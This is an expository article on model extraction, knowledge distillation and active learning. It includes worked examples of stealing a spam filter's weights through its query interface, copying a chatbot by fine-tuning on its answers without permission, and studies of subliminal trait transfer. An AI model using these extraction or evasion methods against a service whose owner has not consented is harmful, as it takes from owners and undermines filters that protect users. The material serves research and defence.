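# Model extraction, knowledge distillation and active learning: how they are related and what an adversarial setting changes

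## Three ways for one model to learn by querying another

Knowledge distillation, active learning and model extraction are ways to train a new model on answers from an existing source, usually another model. In knowledge distillation, an engineer trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one, so that the small model can do the same work with less computation. In active learning, the training algorithm chooses which inputs to get answers for, so that it can learn from fewer examples. In model extraction, which security researchers also call model stealing, someone uses a model's query interface to copy it without the owner's consent.

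The teacher is the model that supplies the answers, the student is the model that trains on them, and the learner is the person or algorithm that picks the inputs and does the training. Security papers tend to call the teacher the "victim" or the "target"; *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) uses all three terms. Learning theorists call it an "oracle", which can also be a human, such as a doctor who labels scans. Active learning is therefore most like extraction and distillation when a program does the labelling.

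### What a query returns

A trained model is a function. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues write it as f: X → Y, where each input x in X is a list of d values called features and Y is the set of possible outputs. For a spam filter, the features might record which words a message contains. A training algorithm sets the model's parameters, the numbers inside the function, by fitting them to examples that come with correct answers. The trained model then gives an output for any input of the right form, even one not among the training examples.

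Many companies sell access to a model without handing it over. A customer sends an input and gets an answer back, often for a small fee per query. Tramèr and colleagues call a model white-box if users can download and run it, and black-box if they can only query it. A learner with black-box access sees only the answers, not the model's parameters, training data or gradients, which measure how the output would change if a parameter changed slightly. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) describes this arrangement as a trade-off between privacy and usability.

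A soft label, which gives a probability for every class, carries much more information than a hard label, which names only the model's top choice, such as "spam" or "car". Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, illustrate the difference with a picture of a BMW. A good image classifier assigns the picture a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot. They think such ratios hold much of what the model has learned about how to generalize, and a hard label omits them.

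The names vary here too. Hinton and colleagues write "soft targets", and *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) contrasts "soft labels" with "hard class labels". Tramèr and colleagues write "confidence values". Of the five prediction services they reviewed in 2016, only PredictionIO returned the class label alone.

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the interface returns only the chosen tokens, a text answer is closer to a series of hard labels than to a soft label.

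### The loop, followed through a spam filter

All three practices follow the same loop. The learner chooses some inputs, sends them to the teacher and records the answers. It then adjusts the student's parameters until the student's outputs on those inputs are close to the teacher's. If the budget allows, it uses what it has so far to choose more inputs and repeats the process. The recorded pairs of inputs and answers are ordinary training data. Hinton and colleagues call the inputs a "transfer set", and *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), a paper on what it means to steal a model, calls the whole collection an "attacker dataset".

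Spam filters are a convenient example because anyone who can send email can query one. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes an adversary who sends messages to a test account behind the filter and observes which ones the filter blocks.

Suppose a spam filter uses only three words as features, "free", "winner" and "meeting". The filter is a logistic regression, which adds a constant to the weights of the words present and turns the sum s into a probability of spam, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It blocks a message when that probability exceeds one half. A learner who knows the form of the model but not its constant or weights sends it four messages.

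| Words in the message | Soft label: probability p of spam | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none of the three | 0.119 | −2.0 | legitimate |
| "free" | 0.731 | 1.0 | spam |
| "winner" | 0.378 | −0.5 | legitimate |
| "meeting" | 0.018 | −4.0 | legitimate |

With soft labels, the student is an exact copy, up to rounding, after a single pass through the loop. Taking ln(p/(1 − p)) recovers the sum behind each answer. The message with none of the words gives the constant, −2. Subtracting the constant from the other rows gives weights of 3 for "free", 1.5 for "winner" and −2 for "meeting".

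With hard labels, the same four messages fit many possible filters. The learner can't tell, for instance, whether "meeting" outweighs "free", so it sends a message with both words, and the filter lets it through (the sum is −1). The learner then sends one with all three words, and the filter blocks it (the sum is 0.5). These six answers determine the filter's decision on all eight possible messages, because they show that "meeting" lowers the sum and "winner" raises it. They don't determine the weights, because a filter with somewhat different numbers could make the same eight decisions.

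Testing every combination of words would have taken only two more queries here, but it is infeasible on a real filter. Lowd and Meek trained theirs on 500,000 Hotmail messages, which gave them almost 290,000 features. One of their procedures starts with a message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, then changes the features of the blocked message one at a time to match the accepted one. At some point the filter's output changes, and the last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. Hard labels can require many more queries than soft labels, even on small models. For logistic regressions trained on public data sets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average with soft labels and about 2,050 with hard ones.

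Learners also differ in how many rounds of queries they make. A distiller can collect the teacher's answers on a fixed set of inputs and then train the student once, while an active learner usually works in many rounds. Extraction can use one round or several. The calculation with soft labels needs one batch of queries, chosen in advance. Tramèr and colleagues also tried adaptive retraining, a method based on active learning that spreads a fixed number of queries over several rounds. The first round uses random inputs, and each later round uses inputs for which the current student's predictions are least certain.

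### Four points of difference

The loop leaves open who chooses the inputs, what each answer reveals, what counts as success, and whether the teacher's owner cooperates. The usual cases look like this:

| | Knowledge distillation | Active learning | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inputs | The learner, often from the teacher's own training data | The algorithm, from available examples or by inventing them | The attacker, from any inputs the interface accepts |
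| What each answer reveals | Soft labels, sometimes the teacher's internal values too | Usually a hard label | Whatever the interface returns |
| What counts as success | A cheaper model that does the task well | Low error from few labels | A close copy, or an equally useful model, from few queries |
| Whether the owner cooperates | Yes | Yes | No |

The choice of inputs depends partly on what data the learner holds. Hinton and colleagues found that the teacher's original training set works well for distillation, and entirely unlabelled examples can also be used. An attacker normally has no access to the training set but, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out, does not have to send realistic inputs. A prediction service will label strange, algorithm-generated images that may baffle a human annotator.

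Distillers can also see more than the teacher's answers. According to *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021), they can use the teacher model itself, its training data, its activations (the intermediate values inside a neural network) and its structure, none of which are available to a black-box attacker. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) agrees that distillation commonly assumes white-box access and the original data, but also cites published methods that use only the teacher's outputs and others that don't need the data. For those methods, much of the technical difference from extraction disappears.

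Success can be measured by task accuracy, which is how often the student gives the correct answer, or by fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the teacher. Suppose the tiny filter, acting as the teacher, blocks a genuine message about a free meeting with the winner of an office raffle. A student that lets the message through gains accuracy but loses fidelity. A company distilling its own filter would be pleased with that student, but a spammer who wants to predict what the filter will block would want the student to copy the mistake. In the simplest form of active learning, the two measures are the same because the oracle's answer counts as correct by definition.

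The owner's consent affects how the owner behaves, though it doesn't change the arithmetic of the loop. A company that distils its own model wants the teacher's answers to be as informative as possible. An owner who objects to copying can round the probabilities, withhold them, raise the price or look for suspicious customers, and the learner may then try to look like an ordinary customer. Tramèr and colleagues list three motives for extraction that give owners reason to object: avoiding query charges, learning about private training data, and finding inputs that evade a detector such as a spam filter.

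### Separate origins

In *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), Angluin studied how an algorithm can learn an unknown concept by asking questions about it. One type of question, the membership query, asks whether a given example belongs to the concept, just as a hard-label query asks a spam filter whether an email is spam. Lowd and Meek brought membership queries into computer security in 2005. Their adversary wanted to get junk mail delivered and didn't need a full copy of the filter. A year later, *Model Compression*, by Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, showed that one small model could learn what a large ensemble, a group of models with pooled predictions, had learned. Hinton and colleagues built on that work in 2015, and a thesis from the same year, *Distilling Model Knowledge*, credits them with the term "knowledge distillation". In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues attacked models they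 had set up in their own Amazon and BigML accounts, through the services' prediction interfaces. Model extraction has since become a standard entry in security catalogues. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, lists it first among eleven major attacks and matches it to entries in the catalogues of NIST, the US standards institute, and MITRE, a US research organisation.

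Lowd and Meek appear to have been the first security researchers to note the overlap with active learning, in a 2005 paper that cites Angluin. They thought the two problems differed significantly, though. Their adversary didn't need to learn the whole boundary between spam and legitimate mail, they assumed no distribution from which messages came, and they measured success by how much the adversary had to spoil a message to get it past the filter.

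The gap narrowed once attackers tried to recover the whole model. Tramèr and colleagues described extraction as a type of learning with membership queries but noted two differences. Learning theorists use the oracle to formalize how one learns from data, whereas an attacker queries an actual function and tries to determine it illicitly. Commercial interfaces also return more informative answers than learning theory had assumed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues went further and formalized extraction as active learning in which the learner can query any input it constructs.

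The link to distillation drew less attention at first. Tramèr and colleagues mentioned it in one sentence, noting that others had used extraction techniques "in a non-adversarial setting" to interpret and compress neural networks. In 2021, *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* argued that distillation is a special case of extraction in which the learner has extra help from inside the teacher. As late as 2025, *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* called the two similar and left the question of how well distillation methods work for stealing models to future work.

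## Knowledge distillation with a cooperative teacher

*Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and Pang, 2023) defines distillation as adjusting the student to minimize its average discrepancy from the teacher on a reference set of inputs. The discrepancy may be in the models' answers, in the values computed inside them, or in how each model relates one input to another. An outsider can usually compare only the answers.

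### The loss and the temperature

A classifier's last layer computes one number for each class, known as a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Hinton and colleagues first divide every logit by a temperature T, so that the probability of class i is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T),

where z_i is the logit for class i. A model in ordinary use has T = 1. Raising T shrinks the gaps between the logits and spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose a teacher receives a photograph of a cat and computes logits of 6 for "cat", 3 for "lynx" and 0 for "bus":

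| Temperature | cat | lynx | bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| T = 3 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

The student's probabilities, q, come from the same formula with its own logits. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, as a weighted sum:

L = α · H(y, q at T = 1) + (1 − α) · T² · H(p at T, q at T).

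Here H(p, q) = −Σ p_i ln q_i is the cross-entropy, which for a given p is smallest when q equals p. The true label y assigns probability 1 to the correct class. Setting α to zero removes the first term, so distillation needs no true labels. Practitioners often replace the second cross-entropy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i). The two differ by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so they train the student in the same way.

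Soft labels teach the student the relative probabilities of the wrong classes. For example, one student might match the teacher's logits of 6, 3 and 0 on the cat photograph, while another has 6, 0 and 3 and so rates the cat as more like a bus than a lynx. With the hard label "cat", both students have a loss of −ln 0.950, or about 0.051, so the loss doesn't favour the better one. With soft labels, training raises the second student's logit for "lynx" in proportion to T(p − q), which is 0.045 at T = 1 and 0.46 at T = 3, so a higher temperature strengthens the correction.

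The loss includes the factor T² because the gradients from the soft labels shrink roughly as 1/T². Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms. At very high temperatures, the second term amounts to the squared difference between the two models' logits, which Caruana's group had already used as a training target. These temperatures make the student copy even the most negative logits, which may be mostly noise. Hinton and colleagues found that a student with only 30 units in each hidden layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4, while all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well for students with 300 or more.

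They tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The teacher made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller network trained without it made 146. The same small network made only 74 when it also had to match the teacher's soft labels at T = 20. In another run, they removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student then misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because it had learned to give 3 too low a probability. When they raised the constant added to its logit for 3, it misclassified only 14. They chose the size of that correction using the test set, which makes the result look better than it should, but a single constant could not have taught the student the shape of a 3. The student learned the shape from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

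### What a consenting owner can supply

| Supplied by the owner | Use in distillation | What an outsider usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | In-distribution inputs, with true labels for the first term of the loss | Public, collected or invented inputs |
| Logits | Soft labels at any temperature | Whatever the interface returns |
| Internal activations | Extra targets for the student's hidden layers | Nothing |
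| Gradients | Finding inputs on which student and teacher disagree | Rough estimates from many queries |
| Architecture | A student with matching layers, or a simplified copy of the teacher | A guess |
| Unlimited queries | Answers for many altered versions of each input, at every stage of training | A paid quota |

An outsider who receives the full list of probabilities can compute the softened version without the logits, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For the cat photograph, this turns 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002 back into roughly 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. But if the service rounds to two decimal places, "bus" becomes 0.00 and the outsider can't recover it at any temperature.

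*Knowledge Distillation*, a survey by Gou, Yu and colleagues (2020), classifies methods by the knowledge the student receives, the training scheme, the architecture of the two models, and the algorithm. It distinguishes three kinds of knowledge. Response-based methods use the teacher's final outputs, as the loss above does. Feature-based methods also train the student's hidden layers to match the teacher's. Relation-based methods compare relationships, such as how similar the teacher's activations are for two different pictures. Like feature-based methods, most of them need access to the teacher's internals.

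Distillation methods can be classified by three training schemes. In offline distillation, the teacher finishes training before the student starts. In online distillation, the two train together. In self-distillation, a network learns from itself, for example when its deeper layers supply targets for its shallower ones. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* applies this classification to model stealing and concludes that only methods that are both response-based and offline are usable. Online methods do not work because an outsider cannot control how the owner trains the teacher.

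Some choices of architecture and algorithm require access to the teacher's internals, while others need only its answers. Making the student a simplified version of the teacher, with fewer layers or less precise numbers, requires knowledge of the teacher's structure. When the teacher is much larger than the student, an outsider can still distil it into a medium-sized "assistant" and then distil the assistant into the student, since both steps need only answers. Data-free distillation, in which a generator creates the inputs, also has versions that work through a query interface.

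### Distillation for language models

A language model's answer is a sequence of tokens. The simplest way to distill such a model is word-level distillation, which applies the loss at every position so that the student matches the teacher's probabilities for the next token. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) instead tried to match the teacher's probabilities for whole sentences. There are too many possible sentences to sum over, so they put all the weight on the one with the highest probability under the teacher. They searched for it with beam search, which extends several promising partial sentences in parallel.

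In their method for machine translation, the developer trains a teacher, uses it to translate every source sentence in the training set, and then trains the student on those translations with ordinary cross-entropy. According to *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), this improved English–German translation by up to 4 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. For a chatbot, the equivalent is to collect prompts, save the teacher's written answers and fine-tune the student on them. The student doesn't need the teacher's probabilities, so it can learn from any service that returns text, whether or not the owner has given permission.

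A student fine-tuned on the teacher's text trains only on passages that a better model wrote. When it later generates text on its own, an early mistake can lead it into passages unlike any it was fine-tuned on. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions that a novice gets into.

In on-policy distillation, the student answers a prompt, the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at each position of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, do this by minimizing the reverse KL divergence, Σ q_i ln(q_i/p_i), averaged over the positions. "Reverse" means that the sum is weighted by the student's probabilities, q, rather than the teacher's, p, so the loss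 is large when the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher gives a low one. Tang and colleagues compute the sum over the whole vocabulary, whereas Thinking Machines Lab uses only the token that the student generated and treats ln p − ln q as a reward. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the reward is ln 0.1, or about −2.3.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of the method in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The teacher solved 20.5% of the test problems, and the student, a model of the same size and architecture, initially solved 14.4%. Training the student on its own answers worked better than training it on fixed ones, and the student eventually outperformed the teacher.

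Developers of large models such as Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 have since used the method after the main training run, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (July 2026) describes adding it to a training framework, where it can be used alone or with reinforcement learning. In the framework's first experiment, a student learned its teacher's shorter reasoning without losing performance and without any reward for correct answers. A stronger teacher doesn't guarantee such gains. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, teacher and student need compatible ways of reasoning, and the teacher must have abilities that the student hasn't already encountered in training.

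In Gou and colleagues' terms, on-policy distillation is response-based, because the student uses only the teacher's outputs, and offline, because the teacher stays fixed. Many outsiders can't use it in this form because it requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and a service that returns only its own text doesn't provide them. The amount of data is an obstacle even when the teacher's owner cooperates. A small Pythia model has 50,304 possible tokens at every position, so distillers often keep only the teacher's probabilities for the few most likely ones.

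### Students that don't match their teachers

In 2021, Stanton and colleagues tested whether all this help makes a student a faithful copy of its teacher when the two are the same size. They used image classifiers and gave student and teacher the same architecture. They dropped the true-label term from the training loss, so the student's only objective was to match the teacher.

A small student network called LeNet-5 agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images after training on enough pictures of handwritten characters. With ResNet-56, a deeper network, and CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80% even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images. When they added only a few, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if it failed to copy some of the teacher's mistakes. Adding more images raised its agreement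 with the teacher but lowered its accuracy. When the teacher combined three networks and was much more accurate than any single student, agreement and accuracy rose together.

Agreement can also be misleading, since two good classifiers will often give the same answer simply because both are right. To check for this, Stanton and colleagues trained other students on an unrelated teacher. Those students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

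The researchers then looked for the cause. Larger students didn't solve the problem, and the researchers found similar gaps with another type of network, with the larger ImageNet collection and with film reviews. Better-chosen training inputs raised agreement only to about 86%. The student often failed to match the teacher even on its training examples. A ResNet-20 student agreed with the teacher on 79% of those examples after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000.

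The student could have matched the teacher perfectly by taking on its exact parameters, but training didn't lead it to that solution. Stanton and colleagues started students part of the way from random parameters to the teacher's final ones. A student that started a quarter of the way there still matched the teacher poorly after training, while one that started three-eighths of the way there reached almost 100% agreement. Starting from the teacher's parameters from before its training didn't help, as agreement on test images was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from a random start.

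These results are for image classifiers of modest size, and the LeNet result shows that close copies are possible on easy tasks. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a similar result for language models. Distillation brought students' reasoning closer to their teachers' than ordinary fine-tuning did, but how closely a student matched its teacher had only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation with how well it performed. An outsider whose student disagrees with the teacher therefore can't assume that better access to the teacher would fix the disagreement.

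### Subliminal learning

A student can also acquire traits that nobody meant to transfer. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, who largely followed the same procedure, describe it step by step:

1. The experimenter instructs the teacher, a language model, to love cats and think about them all the time.
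2. Under that instruction, the teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The experimenter fine-tunes the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. The experimenter asks the student for its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat", although no training example mentions cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with public parameters. It largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, the general-purpose models from which developers make specialized versions. Their explanation was that the effect requires a shared initialization, meaning that teacher and student start from the same parameters.

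A simplified calculation shows why that would matter. Let the student start at parameters θ, and let the teacher have parameters θ + δ, where δ is a small change that gave it the trait. To a first approximation, their outputs on any input differ by Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJδ, where η is a small positive number. The inner product of this step with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative. So whatever the inputs are about, the step doesn't move the student away from the teacher's trait, and it usually moves the student towards it. This guarantee doesn't hold if the student starts from different parameters, because its derivatives are then different.

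In the experiment with numbers, the trait comes from an instruction rather than changed parameters. The calculation still seems relevant, because later work summarized in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that such an instruction acts much like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. The calculation may also explain why a shared starting point made no difference for Stanton and colleagues. It assumes small changes, and their teacher, trained from random parameters, had probably moved too far from its starting point for it to apply.

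Even with a shared base model, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the prompt and on the settings of LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its parameters. The effect vanished when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues, however, got the effect by training all the parameters of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't necessary. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models tested.

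Recent experiments also suggest that a shared initialization makes the effect much stronger but isn't required. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A student built on the same model and trained on these sequences named cats in 57–80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same sequences did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. However, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

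Abilities appear to follow the same pattern. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on answers to unrelated instructions from a teacher with that skill. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a student whose teacher lacked the skill.

Tang and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using Pythia models that differed in one respect at a time. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students trained on numbers favoured the target animal more than any comparison student did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both initialization and the order of their training data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. But with on-policy distillation, where the student learns directly from the teacher's probabilities, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. This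 is partly because those probabilities include the ones for animal names, and removing the names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer.

An outsider who has only the teacher's text can rarely start from the same parameters as the teacher did, and usually has to begin with random parameters or a different public model. But a company may have built its service on a public model that the outsider can also download. Some providers also let customers fine-tune the same base models that they sell access to, which is how Cloud and colleagues trained their GPT students.

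## Active learning and the choice of questions

Active learning is concerned with which inputs to ask about, whereas most work on distillation is concerned with how much a student can learn from each answer. Choosing inputs well matters most when inputs are plentiful but answers take a lot of time or money to obtain. For example, *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) cites an estimate that marking the individual sounds in one minute of recorded speech takes nearly seven hours.

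### Where the inputs come from

| Setting | Source of the inputs | What the learner chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Passive learning | Random draws from the inputs that occur in practice | Nothing, because every input comes with its label |
| Stream-based active learning | The same random draws, one at a time | Whether to request each label as the input arrives |
| Pool-based active learning | A large collection of such draws | Which members of the collection to label |
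| Query synthesis | The learner's own invention | Any input at all, realistic or not |

In the spam filter example, a passive learner trains on a random sample of labelled emails. A stream-based learner decides as each email arrives whether to ask the user to label it. A pool-based learner ranks an archive of emails and asks about the most useful ones. With query synthesis, the learner writes its own messages for the user to label. Pool-based learning is the most common choice in applications, but stream-based learning suits devices with little memory.

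The source of the inputs also affects how to measure error. In the first three settings, the error is the probability that the student misclassifies a new input of the usual kind. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that this measure doesn't suit query synthesis, because the invented inputs are unrelated to the usual ones. Researchers use other measures instead, such as the distance between the student's parameters and the teacher's.

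### Finding a threshold on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the teacher labels every number above a hidden threshold "positive". The student must find the threshold with an error ε of at most 0.001, so it may disagree with the teacher on at most one input in a thousand.

A passive learner can only place the threshold somewhere between its highest negative example and its lowest positive one. To narrow that gap, it needs examples close to the threshold, which turn up only by chance. The probability that n random points all miss a particular stretch containing 0.001 of the inputs is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% for 1,000 points and 5% for 3,000. The learner therefore needs on the order of 1/ε labelled points, or 1,000. Most of these labels add no information. For example, once 0.6 is labelled positive, 0.9 must be positive too.

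A pool-based learner looking for a threshold can collect 1,000 unlabelled points, sort them and query the middle one. If its label is positive, every higher point must be positive too, and the learner next queries the middle of the lower half. Each answer halves the number of undecided points, so about 10 answers settle all 1,000 (2¹⁰ is 1,024). The learner still needs 1,000 inputs, but only about 10 labels. The advantage grows as the permitted error shrinks. Dasgupta notes in *Two faces of active learning* that binary search needs about 20 labels where passive learning needs a million.

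With query synthesis, the learner doesn't need the pool. It can ask about 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and after 10 answers it knows the threshold to within 1/1,024. But knowing the threshold this precisely gives a small error only because the inputs are evenly spread. If nearly all real inputs lay between 0.5000 and 0.5001, the same 10 queries could leave the label of every input in that range undecided.

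Learning theorists usually require a learner to be probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that its error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, often for every possible distribution of inputs. Freund, Seung and colleagues cite a proof by Eisenberg and Rivest that generalizes the example above. It shows that constructed queries can't reduce the number of examples needed for PAC learning, because only random examples show the learner which inputs are common.

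Binary search also needs a positive and a negative input to start from. Suppose the positive inputs form an interval containing 0.1% of all inputs, with negatives on both sides. Until the learner finds a positive input, each negative answer rules out very little, and finding one by random sampling takes about 1,000 labels on average. Dasgupta describes such problems as having a slow first phase, after which the learner can quickly locate the ends of the interval.

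### Halfspaces in d dimensions

A halfspace classifier labels an input x with d features by the sign of w · x, where w is a list of d weights. Its boundary is a flat surface through the origin. Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, proved that the number of labels needed is, up to constant factors,

- (d + log(1/δ))/ε for a passive learner, and
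- at most (d + log(1/δ) + log log(1/ε)) · log(1/ε) for an active learner.

For a fixed δ, and ignoring the very slowly growing log log term, this is on the order of d/ε compared with d log(1/ε). With 100 features and an error of 0.001, these are 100,000 and about 1,000, though the constants could change both figures.

The result holds when some halfspace through the origin classifies every input correctly and the inputs come from a log-concave distribution centred on the origin. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is a concave function, as it is for a Gaussian distribution or a uniform distribution over a convex shape. Balcan and Long extend their results to nearly log-concave distributions and to some kinds of label noise. Without such assumptions, the advantage can disappear. Settles cites a worst case in which an active learner of linear classifiers needs on the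 order of 1/ε labels, no fewer than a passive learner.

Their active algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it fits a halfspace to the labels it has, then requests labels only for inputs in a narrow band around that halfspace's boundary. This works because, if the boundary is wrong by an angle α, nearly all the inputs it misclassifies lie in a band whose width is proportional to α. Labels from outside the band would mostly match what the student already predicts. Each round reduces the angle by a constant factor, so the algorithm can use a narrower band in the next. It needs about log(1/ε) rounds, each with a number of labels roughly proportional to d.

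Query synthesis avoids the assumption about the distribution by measuring error as the distance between the student's weights and the teacher's. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite an algorithm that, in experiments, needed about 2d log(1/ε) invented queries to reduce this distance to ε. They regard such algorithms as ready-made extraction attacks.

### Rules for choosing the next input

For more complicated models, finding the best next query is usually too expensive, so learners rely on simpler rules. The most common is uncertainty sampling, which selects the input that the current student is least sure about. With two classes, this is the input whose probability is closest to 0.5. For a linear classifier, it is the one closest to the boundary, or with the smallest margin. With three or more classes, different versions of the rule can disagree:

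| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Highest probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Input 2 | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

A learner that selects the input with the lowest top probability would choose input 1. A learner that selects the input with the highest entropy, −Σ p ln p, would choose input 2, because the probability for that input is spread over all three classes.

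Settles illustrates the possible gain with 400 points from two overlapping groups. A logistic regression trained on 30 random points classified 70% of the rest correctly, while one trained on 30 points chosen by uncertainty sampling classified 90% correctly. Uncertainty sampling assumes that the student's predictions have low confidence where they are likely to be wrong. If the student makes wrong predictions with high confidence for some group of inputs, the method won't select those inputs for labeling.

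Query by committee replaces the single student with several models, all trained on the same labels, and selects the input on which their predictions differ most. The aim is to shrink the version space, the set of models that fit every answer so far. If half of those models would label an input positive and half negative, either answer eliminates half of them, as in binary search. Committees of two or three models have worked well in practice. The method assumes that the members represent the range of models still possible. If they all make the same mistake on an input, their predictions agree and the method is unlikely to select it.

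A more cautious learner requests a label whenever any two models in the version space disagree about an input, and otherwise fills in the label they all agree on. Dasgupta calls this approach "mellow" because the learner doesn't seek out the most informative inputs. When some model of the right type fits the data perfectly, the learner still needs only about θd log(1/ε) labels, where d is now the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of models is.

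The factor θ, called the disagreement coefficient, is the largest possible ratio of two fractions. The denominator, r, is the largest fraction of inputs on which a model may differ from the best one. The numerator is the fraction of inputs on which at least two of the models within that limit disagree. For thresholds on a line, these models extend a distance r to either side of the best one, so they disagree on a fraction 2r of the inputs and θ is 2.

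Both uncertainty sampling and query by committee tend to select outliers. A bizarre email may lie on the boundary, but learning its label does little to help classify ordinary emails. One remedy is to multiply each input's uncertainty score by its average similarity to the rest of the pool.

Diversity methods instead select inputs that differ from one another. They often look for a core-set, a small subset with a member close to every input in the pool. *Beyond Prompt Count* (2026), which studies the choice of prompts for on-policy distillation, includes a method of this type. The method converts each prompt into a vector, starts with the prompt closest to the centre of the pool, and keeps adding the prompt farthest from those already selected. Such a method doesn't use the student's predictions, so it can work before the student performs well. But it assumes that the student learns different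 things from prompts whose vectors are far apart. If the vectors come from the student's hidden layers, those layers must already represent the inputs well.

Diversity is especially useful when the student requests many labels at once. The 100 most uncertain inputs in a pool may be nearly identical, in which case one label would have been enough. According to Settles, a batch of the most uncertain inputs generally teaches the student less than a random batch of the same size. One solution is to group the uncertain inputs into clusters and request a label for the centre of each.

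### Baum and Lang's blurred characters

Early results for query synthesis were promising when a machine answered the queries. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang used queries to train neural networks with one hidden layer of threshold units. Fitting such a network to a fixed set of examples is NP-hard, but Baum had proved that a learner that also makes queries can efficiently learn networks with up to four hidden units. In experiments where another network answered the queries, the method also learned far more complicated functions.

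For comparison, Baum and Lang trained students from examples alone by backpropagation, the standard method. This gave 97% accuracy when the teacher had 20 inputs and 20 hidden units. When the teacher had 100 inputs and 50 hidden units, the student fitted only 90% of its training data after 150 hours of computing.

In a 1992 experiment, human labellers answered the query algorithm's questions by identifying handwritten characters. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describe a typical query as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. The labellers gave very inconsistent answers, and the attempt failed.

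This failure arises because the learner saves labels by asking about inputs close to the boundary between two classes, as in the threshold example. Angluin and colleagues cite psychological studies showing that people are typically inconsistent about exactly where such boundaries lie. After a wrong answer, binary search discards the half of the range that contains the threshold. Researchers proposed streams and pools partly because they avoid unrecognizable images by using only inputs that occur naturally.

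A trained classifier applies the same calculation to a blur as to a clear 5 and, unless its owner has added randomness, returns the same answer every time. This removes the obstacle that Baum and Lang met, but not the limit that Eisenberg and Rivest found, since precise answers about blurs may give little information about the characters people write.

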